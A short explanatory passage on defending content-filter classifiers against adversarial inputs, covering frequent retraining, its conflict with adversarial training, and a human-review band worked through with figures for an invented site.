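Frequent retraining helped in tests on spam filters and on Chrome's phishing classifier. After Google retrained its image model, though, Juuti and colleagues soon produced a new adversarial image. Frequent retraining also conflicts with adversarial training, which might increase a filter's retraining time from one day to nine. The operator also has to measure false positives after each update, because spam full of ordinary words can train a filter to block legitimate mail.

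**Human review.** A site can block images that score above 0.8, publish those below 0.2, and have staff check the rest. On the invented site, staff would check 1,008 images, 28 of them harmful. If they made no mistakes, only 2 harmful images would be published and only 20 harmless ones would stay blocked. No single threshold in the first section's table does as well on both counts, but the reviewers' time costs money.

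Review also depends on the filter's score, so an attacker who gets an image's score below 0.2 avoids the reviewers. A random check of 1,000 published images would usually find no harmful ones, because only 2 of the 9,002 are harmful. User reports are a more practical way to find them, and the site can then add the reported images to the next round of training.
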